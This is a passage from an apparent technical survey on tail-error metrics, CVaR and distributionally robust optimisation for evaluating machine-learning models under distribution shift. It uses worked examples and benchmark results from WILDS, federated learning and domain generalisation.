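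A new "kind of case" can also be a familiar input with an unfamiliar outcome, so the density ratio has to cover inputs and outcomes jointly. Suppose a model predicts 10 for a certain input. In the source, the outcome is 10 in 95% of such cases and 14 in the other 5%, so the MSE is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. In the target, the two outcomes are equally common, and the MSE is 8. The input is equally common in both domains, so an analyst who checked only inputs would see a ratio of 1 and expect no change. But the pair of this input with an outcome of 14 is ten times as common in the target. The source worst-10% error is 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the target MSE exactly equals the ceiling set by the joint ratio.

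Although this was a relation shift, the source tail error still bounded the target error because the target contained no new input-outcome pairs. If half the target outcomes were 20 instead of 14, the squared error on them would be 100 and the MSE would be 50, which no one could have predicted from the source data.

With continuous outcomes, even a slight relation shift can violate the condition. Suppose a model's errors in the source are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every outcome in the target is 0.1 higher. The MSE rises only from 1 to 1.01, but the ratio of the target error density to the source error density grows without limit for large positive errors, so there is no finite r to put into the formula.

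The task determines whether it is safe to consider only input shifts. In *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong consider it appropriate to assume a fixed relation between inputs and labels when human annotators label the inputs. They consider this assumption too optimistic for a model that predicts reoffending from the type of crime, because income and location also matter, differ between groups and may be missing from the data.

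Stronger assumptions can extend a guarantee to shifts larger than any in the source. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* assumes that the data come from a linear system to which each environment, such as a hospital or a region, adds its own shift. In one of its examples, 90% of the training data have a shift of size 1 in one input and 10% have a shift of size 3 in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs a penalty of at least 10 to cover the rare shift, but that penalty also guards against much larger shifts in the other input. The CVaR version covers the rare shift with a penalty of 1 and a tail size of 0.1. Raising its penalty to 4 doubles the size of the shifts it covers, which extends the guarantee beyond the shifts in the training data.

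However, an environment with unusually noisy outcomes can have an MSE above the guaranteed ceiling even if the method covers its shift. This can happen because an environment's MSE is its squared average error plus the variance of its errors, and the method uses the average variance across all training environments.

### When the ceiling is too high to be useful

The upper bound on the target's mean loss depends on the largest density ratio, r, and on the shape of the loss distribution. If losses are exponentially distributed, the target's mean loss can reach 1 + ln r times the source's, which is 3.3 times at r = 10 and 7.9 times at r = 1,000. If they follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 2, the factor is √r, which is 3.2 at r = 10 and 32 at r = 1,000.

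Large ratios are common when cases have many attributes. If ten independent attributes each become twice as common, cases with all ten become 1,024 times as common, though they may still be very rare. Li and colleagues tested warfarin dosing models on subpopulations defined by any combination of the models' input features. At a tail size of 5%, the worst subpopulation's loss was up to six times the average. For a clinic where some kinds of patient might be 20 times as common, this guarantees only that average error will be no more than six times as high.

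The ceiling also allows for shifts that may not be possible. A joint density ratio lets the worst-case target consist of people whose outcomes were unlucky, even if no change in the mix of inputs could select them. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated regression in which 85% of cases have a positive input and very noisy outcomes, while the other 15% have a negative input and no noise. The line that minimises average absolute error fits the positive side and misses the negative side. Its worst-case error, the average of the worst 15% of individual losses, is about 1.89, largely because of noisy cases on the side it fits well. If only the inputs can shift, the highest possible average error is about 1.16. This is the CVaR of conditional risk, the expected loss at each input, and it is a valid ceiling only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed.

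There are two ways to lower the ceiling without that assumption. One is to set a minimum density ratio as well as a maximum. If every kind of case remains at least b times as common as before (with b below 1) and becomes at most r times as common, the highest possible mean loss in the target is

b × (source mean) + (1 − b) × (source tail error at tail size (1 − b)/(r − b))

This follows from the dual form because a share b of the target must have the source's mix, and only the rest can vary. With b = 0.5 and r = 5.5, the tail size is 0.1 and the ceiling is half the mean plus half the worst-10% error. For the 25 losses, that is 4.4. The mixture in the earlier table of error statistics is therefore also a worst-case mean, taken over targets in which every kind of case is between 0.5 and 5.5 times as common as in the source.

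The other way is to limit the average size of the density ratios instead of the largest one. Li and colleagues describe a family of tail measures that do this by limiting the average of some power of the ratio, so they allow for arbitrarily small subpopulations. For the square, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simple bound:

target mean ≤ source mean + (standard deviation of the loss) × √(mean of w² − 1)

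Suppose one kind of case grows from 0.1% to 5% of the population, a ratio of 50, and all others shrink slightly. If losses are exponentially distributed, the largest ratio gives a ceiling of 4.9 times the source mean, and the mean square of the ratio gives a ceiling of 2.55 times. The mean-square ceiling is also finite for the normally distributed errors that shifted by 0.1, for which the largest ratio was infinite. In that example the ceiling is 1.14 and the true target MSE is 1.01.

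All these upper bounds depend on the density ratio, which cannot be determined from source data alone. It has to come from knowledge of the target or be estimated from target data, and estimating it is difficult.

### DRO and three sets of shifts

The worst mean loss over a set of populations is also what DRO minimises in training. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming minimises the average loss under one known distribution, and robust optimisation minimises the loss in the worst single scenario. DRO minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in an *ambiguity set*, the collection of distributions the modeller considers possible. If that set contains every distribution whose density ratio to the source is at most 1/α, DRO minimises the source tail error at α.

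Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so a set defined by those two values includes many implausible distributions. Later researchers therefore turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, usually the observed data, and they can shrink the radius as data accumulate.

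Chen and colleagues compare three such neighbourhoods, each of which has a formula for its worst mean loss. They differ in what can happen to a fraction ε of the population:

- **Deletion.** The target is what remains after removing a fraction ε of the source. In the worst case, the removed cases are the easiest ones, and the mean loss is the source CVaR at tail size 1 − ε.
- **Addition.** The target is 1 − ε parts source and ε parts anything at all. Statisticians call this Huber contamination. The worst mean loss is (1 − ε) × mean + ε × maximum, where the maximum is over every possible case, including cases that the source never contained.
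- **Replacement.** The target differs from the source in at most a fraction ε of cases, a fraction that statisticians call the *total variation distance*. In the worst case, the easiest cases give way to the hardest possible ones, and the mean loss is (1 − ε) × (CVaR at tail size 1 − ε) + ε × maximum.

Each of the three sets includes model B's target if ε is large enough. For each set, the table gives the smallest such ε and the resulting upper bound on MSE, first assuming that no possible case has a loss above 8.2 and then assuming that losses can be as high as 100.

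| Set of shifts | Smallest ε | Ceiling, maximum loss 8.2 | Ceiling, maximum loss 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 66.7% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Addition | 22.2% | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Replacement | 20.0% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

When the hard cases are already the worst possible, all three sets give the true target MSE. Otherwise, addition and replacement give much higher upper bounds because they allow new cases, which the density-ratio condition rules out. In the deletion formula, a small ε means a large tail, so deleting 10% of the source gives the worst-90% error, which is only 1.09 for model B.

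Chen and colleagues credit the replacement formula to the survey by Kuhn and colleagues and give a new proof, which splits each replacement into a deletion and an addition. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a simpler version for small shifts, which is the source mean plus the total variation distance times the gap between the largest and smallest losses. If 4% of cases change, model B's ceiling is 1 + 0.04 × 8 = 1.32, assuming the maximum loss is 8.2.

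Squared error usually has no maximum, so the ceiling is infinite for both addition and replacement. Chen and colleagues avoid this by finding a bounded region that contains most of the source population and allowing arbitrary additions only inside it. Cases outside the region contribute a separate term, which is finite if very large losses are rare enough. Chen and colleagues use held-out data to check how much of the source population the region contains. By their formula, they need at least 738 held-out cases to certify with 95% confidence that it contains at least 95%.

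For regression, they limit the inputs and the outcome separately. A single region fitted to both could exclude pairs that depart from the source relation, and they expect that relation to change when a model moves to a new setting. They also note that the true level of contamination can't be determined from source data alone, so ε is a choice about how much contamination to protect against.

### Why coherent measures are worst-case means

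Tail error, the mean and the maximum can all serve as ceilings because each is a *coherent* risk measure. Li and colleagues list the conditions, which translate to prediction losses as follows:

1. **Monotonicity.** If one model's loss is at least as high as another's on every case, its risk is at least as high.
2. **Translation equivariance.** Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
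3. **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
4. **Convexity.** The risk of a weighted average of two losses is at most the weighted average of their risks.

Given positive homogeneity, convexity is equivalent to the property that the risk of a sum is never higher than the sum of the risks.

The mean over a single population meets these conditions, and so does any worst-case mean, which is the highest mean over a set of populations. For instance, neither of two losses can have a higher mean in the population that is worst for their sum than in its own worst population. In the earlier example with two errors per case, the worst-10% error was 8 for each error but only 10 for their sum, because no single population could put all its weight on the worst cases for both.

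Conversely, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent metric is the highest mean loss over some set of populations. Kuhn and colleagues attribute this result to Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) and to Delbaen (2002). Choosing a coherent metric therefore amounts to choosing which shifts to guard against. Li and colleagues add that if the metric depends only on the distribution of losses, it is the highest value among some set of weighted averages of tail errors at different tail sizes.

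The loss quantile isn't a coherent risk measure, so there is no single set of target populations over which it equals the worst mean loss for every model. For example, Model B has a source quantile of 0.2 but a target MSE of 2.6.

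## What replaces worst-10% MSE in classification?

The ceiling on a target's mean loss holds for any loss, including the simplest one for a classifier, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mean of this *0-1 loss* is the error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 6 of 100 test cases wrong. Its worst ten cases are the six errors and four correct answers, so its worst-10% error is 60%. If it gets 12 wrong, the worst ten cases are all errors and its worst-10% error is 100%. A classifier that gets 20 wrong also scores 100%. In general,

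worst-α error = the smaller of 1 and (error rate ÷ α)

| Error rate | 6% | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-10% error | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-20% error | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Worst-50% error | 12% | 24% | 40% |

A more accurate classifier never has a higher worst-α error at any tail size, so the curves of two classifiers can't cross, whereas those of two regression models can. Every classifier with an error rate of at least α scores 100%, so the metric can't distinguish between them. The 100% is still a correct upper bound on the error under shift. If errors make up 12% of the source, a target whose density ratios stay within 10 could consist entirely of them.

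The worst-10% error is also ten times the mean error when a loss can take many values but is zero on at least 90% of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the corresponding result for other tail sizes. This would apply to a dosing model if its loss ignored errors within a set tolerance and the errors for at least 90% of patients were within it.

### Why training on the tail leads back to the average

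Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a similar result for DRO. They considered sets of shifts whose *f-divergence*, the average of some convex function of the density ratio, is below a limit. A classifier whose worst-case error rate over such a set is below 100% has a lower worst-case rate than another classifier exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate. If a classifier's worst-case rate is 100%, so is that of every classifier with the same or a higher ordinary error rate.

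This happens because all errors have the same loss, so weighting one error more than another doesn't raise the worst-case error rate. Suppose the mean square of the density ratio can be at most 1.5. The worst-case error rate is then the ordinary error rate plus √0.5 times the standard deviation of the losses, which for 0-1 losses depends only on the error rate. Error rates of 6%, 12% and 20% give worst-case rates of about 23%, 35% and 48%. None of these reaches 100%, but they are in the same order as the ordinary error rates. An engineer who picks a training setting by its worst-case error rate will therefore pick the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

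*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to CVaR with a shorter proof based on the formula for worst-α error. Among deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input, any that minimises the error rate on the training data also minimises worst-α error there. If the lowest achievable error rate is below α, the same classifiers minimise both. Zhai and colleagues assume that each input has only one true label, but the formula doesn't depend on this, because each answer to a labelled case is either right or wrong regardless.

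In practice, training uses a smoother substitute for 0-1 loss, such as log loss (cross-entropy). Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. The first assumes that the modeller knows the true training distribution and can use any function as a classifier. Under these assumptions, DRO with common substitute losses has a solution that makes the same decisions as the most accurate possible classifier for the training distribution. The second result covers binary classifiers trained on finite data. Any point that DRO training could converge to is also one that ERM could converge to with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily.

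The second result also holds for regression, but there the test metric is squared error, so a model trained with a steeper version of squared error may well become more robust by that metric. A classifier trained with a steeper log loss may become more robust in log loss, but its users usually care about the error rate. Hu and colleagues warn that steeper losses make both kinds of model more sensitive to outliers.

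In Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers, DRO training gave a higher average error rate than ERM in all 12 comparisons, although on one dataset the gap was only 0.1 percentage points. On the satimage dataset, the error rate was 25.2% with ERM and 30.8% with DRO. DRO did best on worst-case log loss, which is what it was trained to minimize.

### How randomised ensembles escape

A randomised classifier holds several models and picks one at random for each prediction. Its expected loss on a case is its probability of being wrong, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models, each wrong on 10% of cases, where no two are wrong on the same case. Exactly one model is therefore wrong on half of the cases, and a random pick fails on each of those with probability 0.2. The average error is still 10%, but the worst-10% error falls from 100%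 for a single model to 20%.

They also prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher worst-α error than a deterministic one with the same average error. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the mean of the worst α fraction can't exceed either 1 or the overall mean divided by α. A deterministic classifier always reaches the lower of these two limits.

The error improves only if the evaluator averages over the random pick before taking the tail. If the evaluator ran the ensemble once and scored its answers, about 10% would be wrong and worst-10% error would be close to 100% again. In this example, a majority vote of the five models would be deterministic and always right. The result about ERM still holds because ERM could choose only one of the five models, not their vote.

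To build such ensembles, Zhai and colleagues developed α-AdaLPBoost. The algorithm trains models one after another, each time giving more weight to the training cases that earlier models got wrong. It then sets the probability of using each model to minimise worst-α error on validation data. On one reoffending dataset and three image datasets, the ensembles had much lower worst-α error than ERM when α was small. When α was large, almost all the probability went to the first model, which was trained with ERM, so the ensembles performed about the same as ERM.

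The ensembles improved performance on the tail by giving up some accuracy on the majority group. Zhai and colleagues also point out that people could exploit random decisions, for example by reapplying for a credit card until the model approves them.

### Tails of log loss and Brier score

Log loss depends on the probability the model gave the true class. It is 4.6 if that probability was 0.01 and 1.6 if it was 0.2. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, which makes it the closest equivalent to squared error in regression. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) reports the mean Brier score over the worst 80%, 50%, 20% and 5% of cases. The Brier score for two classes can't exceed 1, but log loss has no maximum, so a single case whose true class got a probability of zero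 makes the mean log loss over the tail infinite.

The tail of either score measures how confident a model is in its worst mistakes, which the error rate leaves out. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers, here called E and F, on two positive and two negative cases. Both give the positive cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 of being positive. E gives the negative cases 0.2 and 0.7, while F gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both are right on three of the four cases, but F is more confident in its mistake, so its worst-25% log loss is 1.61, compared with 1.20 for E.

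Cui and colleagues propose a "fragility index" that focuses on how models rank cases. The ranking error for a pair is the probability given to the negative case minus the probability given to the positive one, so a value above zero means the model ranked them the wrong way round. E and F have the same mean ranking error, −0.3, but the largest is 0.1 for E and 0.2 for F. The evaluator sets a target for the mean ranking error, and the index is the smallest number k for which the mean under any shift stays within

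target + k × (distance of the shift)

For more than two classes, Cui and colleagues average the index over all ordered pairs of classes, which keeps common classes from masking rare ones.

### How calibration changes the tail

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's probabilities, usually to match how often it is right. This can greatly change the tail of log loss without changing any decisions. Each model in the table chooses between two classes and assigns the same confidence to every answer. The first four rows show the same set of answers at four levels of confidence.

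| Error rate | Confidence | Worst-10% error | Mean log loss | Worst-10% log loss | Worst-10% Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.99 | 60% | 0.29 | 2.77 | 0.59 |
| 6% | 0.94 | 60% | 0.23 | 1.71 | 0.53 |
| 6% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| 6% | 0.51 | 60% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 12% | 0.88 | 100% | 0.37 | 2.12 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Mean log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.94, which matches the model's accuracy. The tails of both scores keep falling as confidence drops to 0.51, where the probabilities are almost useless. A model that gives probabilities near 0.5 in every case can therefore get a better tail score than one with accurate probabilities.

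Calibrating every model first doesn't solve the problem. Confidence matches accuracy in the second, fifth and sixth rows, yet of these three models, the one with 20% errors has the lowest worst-10% log loss and the one with 12% errors has the highest. For both of these models, the worst tenth of cases consists entirely of errors, so the metric depends only on their confidence in those errors, and the less accurate model is less confident. Worst-10% log loss also saturates. If the last model kept its confidence at 0.80 but got 30% of cases wrong, its worst-10% log loss would still be 1.61.

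In the earlier log-loss example from Löhr and colleagues, a tail objective rewarded the same kind of hedging by moving the best forecast from 0.8 to about 0.61. They prove that this is a general problem for *strictly proper* losses, such as log loss and the Brier score, for which the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. The tail of such a loss is no longer strictly proper if, when the forecast equals the true probabilities, some outcomes' losses are above the tail's threshold and others are below it. A forecaster can then move probability from likely outcomes to unlikely ones without penalty until the likely outcomes' losses reach the threshold.

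Another of their examples uses a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared differences for both classes, with a threshold of 0.25. The best forecast for the more likely class is about 0.65 whether its true probability is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.99, so a model trained this way would hide large differences in risk.

Reporting the mean loss alongside the tail loss reveals hedging, because hedging raises the mean. In tests on medical images, Löhr and colleagues report the mean log loss and the worst-1%, worst-5% and worst-20% values. They also include a baseline that gives every class the same probability, to catch methods that make only trivial predictions.

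For accurate and very confident models, the worst-10% log loss provides little information beyond the mean. In the first row of the table, correct answers have losses near zero, so the worst-10% log loss is 9.7 times the mean, close to the maximum of ten.

### Tails of decision costs

If some mistakes are worse than others, the loss can be a penalty assigned to the decision. In a simulated hospital triage task, Löhr and colleagues set the penalty at 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis, 4 for sending home a patient with flu and 6 for treating a healthy patient for flu.

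Suppose two triage models each make the wrong decision for 12% of patients, so both have a worst-10% error of 100%. The first model's errors are sending home patients with sepsis (2% of all patients, at a cost of 20 each) and patients with flu (10% of all patients, at a cost of 4 each), so its worst-10% cost is (2 × 20 + 8 × 4) ÷ 10 = 7.2. The second model's errors are all healthy patients treated for flu, at a cost of 6 each, so its worst-10% cost is 6. Sending everyone to intensive care would give a worst-10% cost of 8, because more than half of the patients are healthy and the cost of sending each of them there is 8.

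The tail of costs measures how much harm the worst decisions do. Hu and Zhai's results don't apply to it, because mistakes no longer all have the same loss. Recalibration changes the tail only if it changes a decision. The difficulty is agreeing on the costs, which can't be determined from the data.

### Error rates for classes and for similar cases

Per-class error shows which classes a model fails to recognise. Suppose 10% of cases belong to a rare class. Classifier G is wrong on 6% of cases in each class, while classifier H is wrong on 2% of the common class and 42% of the rare one. Both have an overall error rate of 6% and a worst-10% error of 60%. If the rare class grows to 30% of the target and cases within each class stay the same, H's error rate rises to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 42% = 14%, while G's stays at 6%. Under such a pure label shift, per-class error rates and the new class shares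 determine the target error rate exactly.

Hu and colleagues propose a "structural adversarial risk" as a replacement for worst-case error over individual cases. It is the highest error rate over shifts that change only the proportions of classes or of other categories chosen in advance. For moderate shifts, with a limit δ on the mean square of the density ratio minus 1, it equals

error rate + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rates across categories)

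The calculation weights each category by its share of the source. With δ = 0.5, G scores 6% and H scores 6% + 0.71 × 12% = 14.5%.

This metric can rank models differently from the average error rate. On a dataset called blood, ERM had an average error rate of 22.4%, but its worst-case rate under changes in class proportions was 62.3%. A classifier that Hu and colleagues trained to minimise structural risk had a higher average error rate, 33.4%, but a much lower worst-case rate, 36.7%. Across the 12 comparisons, this training lowered the worst-case rate in 11 and left it almost unchanged in the other. The training does not protect against shifts within a class, such as a harder mix of cases with the same label.

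An evaluator can also average 0-1 losses over similar cases, whatever their class, and take the tail of the resulting error rates. This tail shows whether mistakes are concentrated in some kind of case. Suppose one model has a 60% error rate on a fifth of the population and makes no mistakes elsewhere, for an overall rate of 12%. Another has a 20% error rate on every kind of case. Their worst-10% error rates are 60% and 20%, so the model that is less accurate overall does better in the tail.

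The result depends on which attributes define similar cases. For 0-1 loss, the error rate for each kind of case is the conditional risk that Li and colleagues use. If the attributes include both the full input and the outcome, a deterministic classifier's error rate for each kind of case is 0 or 1, and the tail saturates as before.

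## Should the tail be taken over examples, groups or domains?

The sorting procedure for tail error works on any list of numbers, including losses on single examples and average losses for users, named groups such as regions, or whole domains or tasks. The choice of unit determines what kind of failure the metric can detect.

Suppose model B's 100 test cases include ten from each of ten users, and five of the users live in each of two regions. B has a squared error of 8.2 on each of ten hard cases and 0.2 on each of the rest. The table compares two ways the hard cases could be spread among the users.

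| Unit ranked | One hard case per user | All hard cases from one user |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth of examples | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Worst tenth of users | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Worse of the two regions | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In the first column, every user gets a bad prediction one time in ten, so the tail error is high over examples but as low as possible over users. In the second, one user gets only bad predictions, but the regional figure mostly hides this because it averages that user's error with those of four well-served neighbours.

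If users are weighted by their number of cases, the tail error over users can't exceed the tail error over examples at the same tail size, because the worst tenth of users, for instance, holds a tenth of the examples. It can be higher if every user counts equally. If ten users supply one case each and ninety supply 11 each, the worst tenth of users may hold only 1% of the cases, so their error can be as high as that of the worst 1% of examples rather than the worst 10%.

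Each unit also corresponds to a set of shifts. A tail over users bounds the average error in a target where the mix of users changes but each user's cases stay the same. In the first column, no such change can move the MSE from 1.0. But if all ten users began to submit more hard cases, the MSE would rise, and this could not have been predicted from the tail over users.

### Four tail metrics in the WILDS benchmark

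In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice and chose the metrics with experts in each field. Some metrics are averages, but four measure performance on the part of the target where the model does worst. The scores below are for models trained with ERM.

| Dataset | Task | Metric | Score | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Star rating from a review | 10th percentile of accuracy per reviewer | 53.8% | 71.9% |
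| FMoW | Land use from a satellite image | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from a satellite image | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 92.2% |

For Amazon and CivilComments, the comparison score is average accuracy, so some gap would exist even without any shift. For FMoW and PovertyMap, it is the same tail metric for a model that also trained on target data, so the gap comes closer to isolating the effect of the shift.

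The metrics also differ in what they rank. Amazon has many reviewers, none of whom appears in both training and test data, and a percentile keeps one unusual reviewer from determining the score. FMoW has only five named regions, so the worst tenth is less than one region and the metric uses the worst region instead. The FMoW evaluator leaves out a sixth category, "Other", so images in it can never determine the score. CivilComments takes the lowest true positive or true negative rate across eight demographic identities that a comment may mention.

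PovertyMap's metric is a correlation, not an average of errors on single cases, so it isn't a tail of losses. Splitting urban from rural areas still matters. Suppose the wealth index averages 1 in urban areas and −1 in rural ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each and equal numbers of both. A model that could only tell urban places from rural ones, and otherwise guessed at random within a narrow range, would have a correlation of about 0.71 over all places and about zero within each type. The lower of the two within-type correlations would reveal this failure, but not that of a model that overestimated every rural area's wealth by the same amount, because adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged.

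### Recent scores on FMoW and iWildCam

In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new method, LADDER, on two WILDS datasets. LADDER trains a separate classifier for each source domain. For a new domain, it gives more weight to classifiers from source domains whose images have a similar style, which it can judge without labels. One of the datasets, iWildCam, consists of wildlife photographs from camera traps, and its test photographs come from different cameras than its training photographs.

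The table compares LADDER with ERM and two other methods. ARM-CML adjusts its predictions to a summary of the target's unlabelled images, and EQRM trains on a quantile of the per-domain losses. All figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | FMoW, all images | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, all images | iWildCam, average over species | iWildCam, average over cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
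| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 | 33.3 |
| EQRM | 46.9 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 10.5 | 32.2 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 29.5 | 54.1 | 14.7 | 49.5 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 11.6 | 50.0 |

On FMoW, LADDER raised overall accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over ERM but worst-region accuracy by only 0.8 points, less than the standard deviation of ERM's score across runs (1.9 points). Most of the improvement was therefore in other regions.

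On iWildCam, the best method depends on the unit averaged over. LADDER was the most accurate over all images and, narrowly, over cameras. ARM-CML had the highest macro F1 score, which weights every species equally and penalizes both missed animals and false identifications. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 as the dataset's main metric because rare and endangered species matter most to ecologists.

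These scores help compare methods within the paper, but not judge progress since 2020. The LADDER experiments use 64 source cameras, whereas the original benchmark, on which ERM's macro F1 was 31.0, has over 200. All the methods in the table also start from ResNet-50, an image network from 2016, so larger current models may score quite differently.

### The 10th percentile and the mean of the worst tenth

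Amazon's 10th percentile is the loss quantile applied to users. It is the accuracy that only a tenth of users fall below, and it doesn't measure how far below they fall. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 users, and the eleventh-lowest accuracy is 54% for both. The ten lowest accuracies are all 50% for the first model and all 10% for the second. Both models have a 10th percentile of 54%, but the mean accuracy for the worst tenth of users is 40 percentage points lower under the second.

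Researchers in federated learning often report the mean over the worst tenth of devices instead. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones or sensors, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed the q-FFL objective, which gives more weight to devices with higher losses. It raises each device's average loss to the power q + 1 and adds up the results, so during training a device with twice the loss of another has 2^q times the weight. Setting q to 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large q makes the worst device dominate.

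| Dataset | q | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of devices | Best tenth of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 0 → 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
| Synthetic data | 0 → 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Tweets | 0 → 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0 → 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The gain for vehicle sensors is large, with almost no loss in average accuracy. The gain on Shakespeare's text is within the variation between runs. For tweets, the best tenth of devices scored exactly 100% both times, while the worst tenth scored below 25%. Devices with very few test examples could account for part of this spread.

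The benefit did not carry over to a later test. Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023), in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with each user as a client. The worst tenth of clients had an average accuracy of 14.8% under ordinary training, 14.7% with q at 0.1 and 11.7% with q at 5. At q = 5, the variance between clients, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues use as their main measure of fairness, improved from 9.2 to 8.0, even though accuracy fell on average and for both the best and worst tenths. A tail mean avoids this problem because a loss of accuracy among better-served users can't raise it.

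Iacob and colleagues also compared the shared model with models that each client trained alone. On handwritten characters, fair training could double the number of clients who would have done better alone. This comparison ranks clients by how much they gain from the shared model, so a client with hard data doesn't automatically count as badly served.

### Tails over training domains and tasks

The tail can also be taken over whole domains. The EQRM algorithm, from *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood et al., 2022), computes a model's average loss in each training domain and minimises the loss quantile of these averages. With a tail size of 0.1, about nine in ten future domains should have an average loss below that quantile, if they come from the same distribution as the training domains.

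The number of domains limits this guarantee, however many examples each domain contains. In the LADDER experiments, FMoW has 11 source domains, one for each year. With a tail size of 0.1, the quantile taken directly from the 11 yearly average losses is the second-highest, so the average loss in the worst year could be arbitrarily high without changing it. The guarantee also covers only the kind of domain used in training. FMoW's training domains are years, but its test metric ranks regions, and a model can perform consistently from year to year while doing badly in Africa every year. This may be one reason why EQRM did not improve worst-region accuracy, although its score was within the variation between runs.

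Averaging error over the worst tenth of tasks becomes practical when there are many tasks. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) averages each task's MSE over the worst 50%, 30% and 10% of tasks in few-shot regression. Each task is a sine curve with its own height and phase, which the model must fit from a few points. The paper's method predicts which tasks will be hard after the next training step and trains on those. It had the lowest error at all three tail sizes.

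They also tested it on simulated robots, where a higher reward is better. In a task of landing a spacecraft with varying engine strength, the average reward over the worst tenth of settings was 185.5 with ERM and 265.8 with their method. DRM, an earlier method that concentrates on high-risk tasks, scored 96.8, so focusing on the tail in training doesn't guarantee better worst-case results in testing.

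Averaging within a task hides the same failures as averaging within a user. If each engine setting were a task and a lander crashed on one attempt in ten under every setting, all tasks would have the same crash rate, so the worst tasks would look no worse than the average.

### Small groups look worse than they are

Suppose every user has a true accuracy of 0.70 and supplies 20 test examples. By chance alone, about 5% of users will have 10 or fewer correct predictions, and about 11% will have 11 or fewer. The 10th-percentile user therefore has 11 correct out of 20, an apparent accuracy of 0.55, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. The mean accuracy of the worst tenth is 0.51. Among 1,000 such users, the lowest score would typically be about 0.35.

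| Test examples per user | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of every user | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Apparent 10th percentile | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Apparent mean of the worst tenth | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Fixing this requires more examples per user, not more users. Test sets of this size are common. In the handwriting data that Iacob and colleagues used, clients had 226 samples on average, with about 23 (10%) for local testing.

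Jiang and colleagues call worst-location accuracy on iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset, "extremely brittle", because some cameras supplied only a handful of test images, so a single error can decide the result. All 12 methods and variants they tested scored 0.00, so the metric could not distinguish between them.

The simplest remedy is a *minimum group size*. Jiang and colleagues averaged accuracy only over the 35 cameras with at least 50 images. The worst of these cameras still had an accuracy below 2% under every method, averaged over runs. Chance cannot explain this failure, because a model that was right half the time would almost never get 50 images in a row wrong. The filter removed much of the noise, but the minimum was still too close to zero to rank the methods. An average over the worst several cameras might rank them.

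A minimum group size excludes groups with little data, such as new users, small clinics or remote cameras, and the model may perform worst on them. The choice of minimum also affects the result. With minimums of 25, 50, 100 and 200 images, LADDER's average over cameras was 51.5%, 50.0%, 47.8% and 51.6%. This 3.8-point range is larger than the half-point gap between LADDER and ARM-CML, so an evaluator should fix the minimum in advance and report how many groups and examples it removes.

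*Shrinkage* keeps the small groups but moves their scores towards the overall average:

adjusted score = overall average + w × (observed score − overall average)

w = (variance of true accuracy) ÷ (variance of true accuracy + variance due to sampling)

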